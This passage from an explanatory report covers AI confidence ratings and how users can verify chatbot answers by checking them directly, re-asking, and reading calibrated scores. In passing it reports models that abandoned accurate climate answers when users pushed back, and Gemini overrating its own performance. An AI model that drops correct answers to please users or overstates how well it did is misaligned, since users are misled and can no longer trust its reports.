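On balance, developers should show a number only after recalibrating it on marked answers to similar questions, and should explain it with wording such as "about seven in ten answers with this rating were right". When a program can check the rule, its result is more useful than any percentage. Developers who have neither marked answers nor such a program could hide the numbers and show a note such as "check this answer" when confidence is low. Users might then take the absence of a note as approval. None of the experiments described here compared these designs.

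### What a user can do

The most dependable step is to check the answer against the rule directly. Users can check a text by searching for the letter "e" or using a word processor's word count, and a timetable by going through the conditions one by one. For a company's policy, they can read the policy. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's reply linked to a page that contradicted it. When the rule is clear and the check is complete, no experiment is needed to show that this step works. Asking the chatbot how well it did is no substitute. Gemini, for example, overestimated how well it had guessed sketches.

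When a direct check isn't possible, the user can ask again in a new conversation. If a question has only one correct answer and the two replies differ, at least one is wrong. Matching replies can still both be wrong, and the chance of that depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. On a yes-or-no question, two matching answers are right 69% of the time (0.36/0.52). With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, they are right 87% of the time. Both figures are too high if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it helps to reword the question the second time.

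There is good evidence that agreement among repeated answers is informative, including Tao and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini. However, this evidence comes mainly from factual questions and from more repetitions than most users would try. Arguing with the model in the same conversation is a worse test, because the model may change its answer to agree with the user. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London abandoned accurate answers about climate after users challenged them.

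A user can also ask the model for a numerical confidence rating, treating a low rating as a warning and a high one as weak evidence that the answer is right. What counts as low depends on the model. For GPT-4o on the Wikidata questions, even 90% was a reason for doubt. Ratings are weaker evidence of whether a model followed instructions about form, since the small models' ratings of their own IFEval replies were almost no help in spotting failures.
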